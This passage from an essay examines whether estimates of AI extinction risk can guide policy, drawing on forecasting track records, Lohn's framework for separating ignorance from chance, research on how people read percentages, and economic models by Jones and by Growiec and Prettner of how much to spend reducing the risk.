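An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might vary by only about 20 percent depending on which drivers count as similar, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to estimate. They quote Philip Tetlock's example of a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent but could be treated as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

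More data on present harms wouldn't solve this. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that a trendline fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. That trendline would describe current systems, but the worry is about future ones.

Forecasters can sometimes use a theory in place of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to larger, rarer impacts. Data from nuclear tests helps physicists work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by using the brain as a comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind such estimates far weaker than those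 about asteroids, and an estimate of computing power does not show whether people would lose control of AI.

Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which multiplies judgments together, doesn't fill this gap, but it partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's request that forecasters explain their process and evidence.

Without past cases or theories to draw on, nobody can prove a figure, but some figures may still be more reasonable than others. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that governments don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion. Governments have no past invasions to count and no forecasters with a record of predicting them, so officials must be judging that an invasion is unlikely. They need the same kind of judgment to decide whether AI deserves more attention than aliens do.

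### Forecasting records

A good track record can make people trust a forecaster who can't explain an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could do this for extinction, partly because ordinary scores penalize exaggerating rare dangers too little for anyone to detect it. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the Brier score reliably showed that the first is better. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, would still require about a hundred million.

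This claim is too strong. The numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1 percent. About 80,000 questions, including about 800 in the rare range, would then be enough for the Brier score. The second forecaster's answers would imply that about eight of those 800 events will happen, when on average only four would. An organizer could also ask only about rare events.

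Narayanan and Kapoor make a better argument with the example of a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year. Skill at one kind of question may not carry over to a very different kind, and the same doubt applies to someone who is excellent at forecasting AI.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice group 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

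| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
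| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August, and four had failed, one each by Hinton, Musk, Amodei and Altman. The sample is very small, and the site chose the predictions for being high-profile. The result is also compatible with Todd's, although the two seem to conflict, because the site counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a miss, while Todd's standard treats it as nearly right.

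Todd scored forecasts of how fast AI would improve. The risk of extinction also depends on what superhuman AI would do and whether people could stop it, and no one has a track record of predicting either. His scoring therefore doesn't show that Amodei's 25 percent deserves more trust than the superforecasters' fraction of 1 percent.

Todd's result justifies raising the superforecasters' extinction forecasts, which are probably too low if they expect AI to improve too slowly. In the 2022 tournament, their median rose to 1 percent when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, which gives a rough idea of the size of the correction. The full correction could be larger, since AGI might arrive decades before 2070 and leave more time for a disaster. Still, most of the gap between 1 percent and Hinton's 10 to 20 percent seems to come from different views of what happens after AGI arrives.

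*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, raises the same problem. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on measures they could quantify, and later revised this to about 75 percent. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. AI kills nearly everyone in one of its two endings, but checking the scenario's forecasts of benchmarks and revenue doesn't test that ending.

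### Whether a government can avoid the question

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with people who defend, in principle, assigning probabilities to unique events. They object only that the probabilities given for AI extinction have no adequate basis. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a Doom Debates podcast episode about their essay, therefore partly misreads them when it accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, comes closer to the actual disagreement in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy even when the system isn't purely physical.

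The main reason to give these figures weight is that governments can't avoid making a decision, since allowing AI companies to continue is also one. Officials who reject a costly restriction are acting as if the risk were too small to justify it, or as if the restriction wouldn't help. Their choice depends on an estimate of the risk, even if they never state it or put a number on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development because, they say, such policies are likely to increase the risk of extinction. This is also a claim about how likely an unprecedented event is. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it. A reader made a similar point in a comment under their essay, asking whether uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument.

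They partly answer this in a footnote, arguing that the burden of proof isn't equal because the people who want to restrict others' freedom are the ones who rely on high estimates. They recommend policies that would do good whether the risk is large or negligible. The same reader agreed but added that policies should also do good if the risk is high. A requirement to report dangerous failures might do good in both cases. A ban on superintelligence would do good if the risk is high but probably not if it is negligible, so a government considering one has to ask how large the risk is.

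The case for precautions can also rest on a rough estimate. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is even a 1 percent chance that, within a decade, we will develop technology we can't be confident humanity would survive. Giving that a 1 percent chance is a weaker claim than giving extinction a 1 percent chance, because humanity might well survive such technology.

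A rough estimate can rule out a near-zero risk for someone who accepts a few other judgments. Suppose a senator thinks superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050. To put the total risk of extinction by then below 0.1 percent, the senator would have to be more than 99.8 percent sure that superintelligence wouldn't kill everyone if it arrived. Few people can claim to understand future AI that well. But the argument applies only to someone who accepts the 50 percent chance, and a skeptic may also think that killing eight billion people is extremely hard for anyone. In the 2022 tournament, the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave answers that Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't distinguish from zero on the published chart.

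### Separating ignorance from chance

One difficulty is that a single percentage combines what a speaker knows with what the speaker doesn't. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to keep them apart. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. He gives three reasonable answers to questions about rolling a star:

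- The evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. Lohn calls this Belief.
- A star is plausible to a degree of 4/6, because only two sides are known not to have one. He calls this Plausibility.
- The probability is 1/3, if the unseen sides resemble the ones already seen.

For AI, Lohn suggests that experts state how certain they are of catastrophe (C), how certain they are of no catastrophe (N) and how much they don't know, with the three adding up to one. In his examples the probability is the share of the evidence that points to catastrophe:

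p = C / (C + N)

An expert who assigns 0.25 to belief, 0.75 to disbelief and 0 to uncertainty has a probability of 25 percent and no doubts about it. One who assigns 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 also arrives at 25 percent, but on almost no evidence. An interviewer who asks for a p(doom) gets the same number from both. Listeners can learn more about how little Hinton knows from the very wide range he gave ABC radio than from his 10 to 20 percent.

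Lohn wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that a disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The second question would have been a good one for Jensen Huang, who put the risk at zero. A legislator who hears that both kinds of evidence are weak has a good reason to fund research, but would still have to decide what to do in the meantime. Lohn's three numbers don't show how to divide the unknown portion between the two outcomes.

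### How people use and hear percentages

Gold objects that a percentage makes a guess sound as if it were based on evidence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he argues, epidemiologists understood the biology and could study infected populations and compare earlier outbreaks, while people who estimate extinction risk from AI have nothing comparable. He adds that many of them are young programmers who know little about biology, infrastructure or government, and points out that Evan Hubinger graduated from college in 2019. He also recommends a post in which the software engineer Bryan Cantrill calls it irresponsible for technologists to spread this kind of fear.

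Shendruk makes the same complaint about reputation, writing that the public has to "trust the source, not the method." This criticism applies to Hinton better than Gold's remarks about age do.

Gold proposes warning people and explaining what could go wrong, without giving a number. But a famous scientist's warning still carries authority without a percentage. A Nobel laureate who says "AI could kill everyone" may frighten people as much as one who says "10 percent", and the vaguer claim is harder to dispute. With a number, Huang can at least say which claim he rejects. Gold himself writes that AI "poses serious risks", and a reader can't tell from this whether he thinks the chance of extinction is 5 percent or 0.005 percent.

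Experiments suggest that the meaning of such numbers isn't always clear. *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, reports that people asked about probabilities said 50 more often when they could answer in their own way than when they had a printed scale from 0 to 100 in front of them. The likely explanation is that many people use "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know", and that the scale makes them think about the number.

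Hinton gave almost exactly this reason for starting from 50 percent. Such answers can distort an average. If nine people put a risk at 1 percent and the tenth says 50 percent to mean "I don't know", the average is 5.9 percent, nearly six times the estimate of the other nine. The experiments didn't include AI researchers, who are more used to probabilities, but Hinton's remark suggests that experience doesn't prevent such answers.

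In *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues showed participants numerical estimates supposedly made by other people, some rounder and some more precise. Participants took precision as a sign of confidence and preferred to rely on the people who gave precise answers.

"Ten to 20 percent" is a wide range with round ends, so this effect should do little to make Hinton sound sure of himself. It would do more for Roman Yampolskiy, who gave a figure of 99.999999 percent. It could also affect formal estimates, such as the tournament's 0.38 percent or the Automated AI Risk Outlook's 12.3 percent, since both are exact medians calculated from rough opinions. Anyone publishing such figures for legislators would do better to round them and show how widely the answers varied.

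Narayanan and Kapoor say that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They prefer the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, which gives no number, even though they strongly disagree with it. The statement makes clear what its signatories want, but a finance ministry couldn't use it to decide whether to spend a million dollars or a hundred billion.

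### What else people could discuss

Harford objects to p(doom) because of what it replaces. He compares many predictions to conversational snack food, and notes that others serve to attract attention or build a reputation. He retells a story about Louis XI of France, who planned to execute his astrologer and asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer survived by saying he would die three days before the king. Hinton, too, gives his 10 percent figure partly to change what his listeners do.

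An accurate estimate can still omit what policymakers need to know. Harford describes planners at a mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government couldn't tell from a correct p(doom) of 10 percent whether to guard against engineered viruses or AI systems that escape from a company's servers. Harford thinks the serious conversations are about how to regulate AI, protect jobs, limit misinformation and prevent AI from killing everyone.

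It's less clear that trading numbers displaces these conversations. Chuck Schumer's question took a few minutes of an hour on risk, and the participants had already submitted written arguments. A number can also start a discussion if someone asks why it is 10 and not 1, and the ritual Harford dislikes is trading numbers without asking this.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, tried to think through the risk without starting from a number. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), published on October 16, he explains that he had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he might have to do if he took it seriously. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he believed there was a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years and wasn't making a big effort to reduce the risk. He stopped avoiding the subject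 after Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, gave up mathematical research for AI safety and asked him to advise a new institute.

Gowers describes the debate as a series of layers, with the objections that occur to people at once in the first, the usual replies in the second, and so on. In a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded in January 2025, he mainly argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now considers that a first-layer argument, and thinks anyone who relies on one should at least know that there are replies. He hopes to nudge readers toward taking the problem seriously, but says he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position on the risk.

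He does use a number to explain why mathematicians might help, writing that if they reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. This calculation still depends partly on how large the risk is. Eight million is right if the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 10 percent to 9.9, which is possible only if the risk was already at least 0.1 percent. If mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of the existing risk, they would save about 800,000 expected lives at a risk of 10 percent and only 8,000 at 0.1 percent.

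### Which decisions depend on the number

Gowers's arithmetic is an example of an expected loss, the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. With eight billion people alive, extinction has an expected loss of 8 million lives at a risk of 0.1 percent, 80 million at 1 percent, 800 million at 10 percent and 1.6 billion at 20 percent. All four are enormous, but a government also has to compare them with the cost of doing something and with how much that would help. If a policy costs C per person and removes a share r of the risk, and V is the value of a life, the policy is worthwhile when:

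p > C / (r × V)

American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules. The costs and effects in this table are invented.

| Policy | Cost per person | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile above | At 0.1% | At 1% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests and incident reports | $100 | 2% | 0.05% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large research program | $10,000 | 20% | 0.5% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
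| Long pause in AI development | $250,000 | 50% | 5% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent ban | $1.2 million | 80% | 15% | No | No | No | Yes |

With these inputs, the case for testing doesn't depend on whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 20 percent. The case for the research program depends on whether it is 0.1 percent or 1 percent, which is roughly where superforecasters and AI experts disagree. Only the case for the permanent ban depends on which end of Hinton's range is right. A legislator who wants to use his figure could therefore first ask which policy it is supposed to support.

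A policy's effect on the risk matters as much as the size of the risk. If the research program removed 2 percent of the risk instead of 20 percent, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 5 percent. People have spent far more time asking one another how large the risk is than how much a policy would reduce it.

The calculation becomes less reliable as the risk grows. The $10 million figure comes from choices about small risks. It implies that a person would pay $2 million to remove a 20 percent risk of death, and most people don't have that much. The calculation also leaves out people who might be born later. Narayanan and Kapoor warn about the opposite error, which they compare to Pascal's wager. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss because of all those future people, even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. The table avoids this error by counting only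 people who are alive, and some of the expensive policies still pass.

### Charles Jones on how much to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones works out a fuller version of this calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). He begins with COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent and led the United States to give up about 4 percent of its GDP through reduced economic activity. He doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount, but he asks what similar reasoning would imply for AI.

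At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. In the main case of Jones's model, the 1 percent risk arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones gives no value to future generations in this case.

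| Risk without spending | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP |
| 0.1% | Nothing |

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was zero in about a third of the runs. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is usually justified. DT Next's *Future-proofing* puts that at about $300 billion.

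Jones assumes a 1 percent risk over ten years rather than estimating it with his model. He calls the figure a reasonable benchmark and supports it with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median answer was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. He also names Hinton and Amodei among the experts who have warned of catastrophe. He meant the figure to be cautious, but one of the survey questions with a 5 percent median covered a whole century and included outcomes that people would survive. Spread evenly, 5 percent in a century comes to about 0.5 percent in ten years, half of Jones's main figure. His conclusion still holds at that level, where the optimal spending in his model to reduce the risk is 8.3 percent of GDP.

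Jones's case for spending depends on how large the risk is. By his rough formula for when spending is worthwhile, the best amount falls to zero once the risk is below about a third of 1 percent, if his other inputs stay the same. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for 2050 was 1.1 percent, close to his main case, while the superforecasters' was 0.03 percent, far below the cutoff. His formula requires the risk without any spending, which isn't quite what these forecasts measure, because they already allow for whatever precautions people take. Even so, a government would spend a large part of its national income if it trusted the experts and nothing if it trusted the superforecasters.

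A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a forum post that drew on Jones's work, hadn't read the paper but wondered how much risk it assumed each dollar removes. The commenter said that many people who work on AI safety accuse one another of making things worse, and feared that a sudden $100 billion a year would also make things worse. Jones varies how well the money works, from not at all to very well, but in his model spending can only lower the risk or leave it unchanged. The model therefore can't represent a safety program that speeds up dangerous research.

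Growiec and Prettner reach a different answer from Jones for very small risks. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year even if the risk is as low as Yann LeCun thinks. The answers differ partly because Growiec and Prettner ask what people should pay to remove the danger completely, whereas Jones asks what they should spend on measures that may not work well.

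Economists also disagree about whether to build such AI. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even if it raised economic growth to 30 percent a year, society should develop it only if the one-time risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. An earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), found that much larger risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer. A person who expects to die within a few decades has more to gain from a cure for aging than from a higher income, and may accept some danger to get it. If Growiec and Prettner are right, even the bottom of Hinton's range is about 35 times the acceptable risk, so the decision would be the same whether he said 10 percent or 20.
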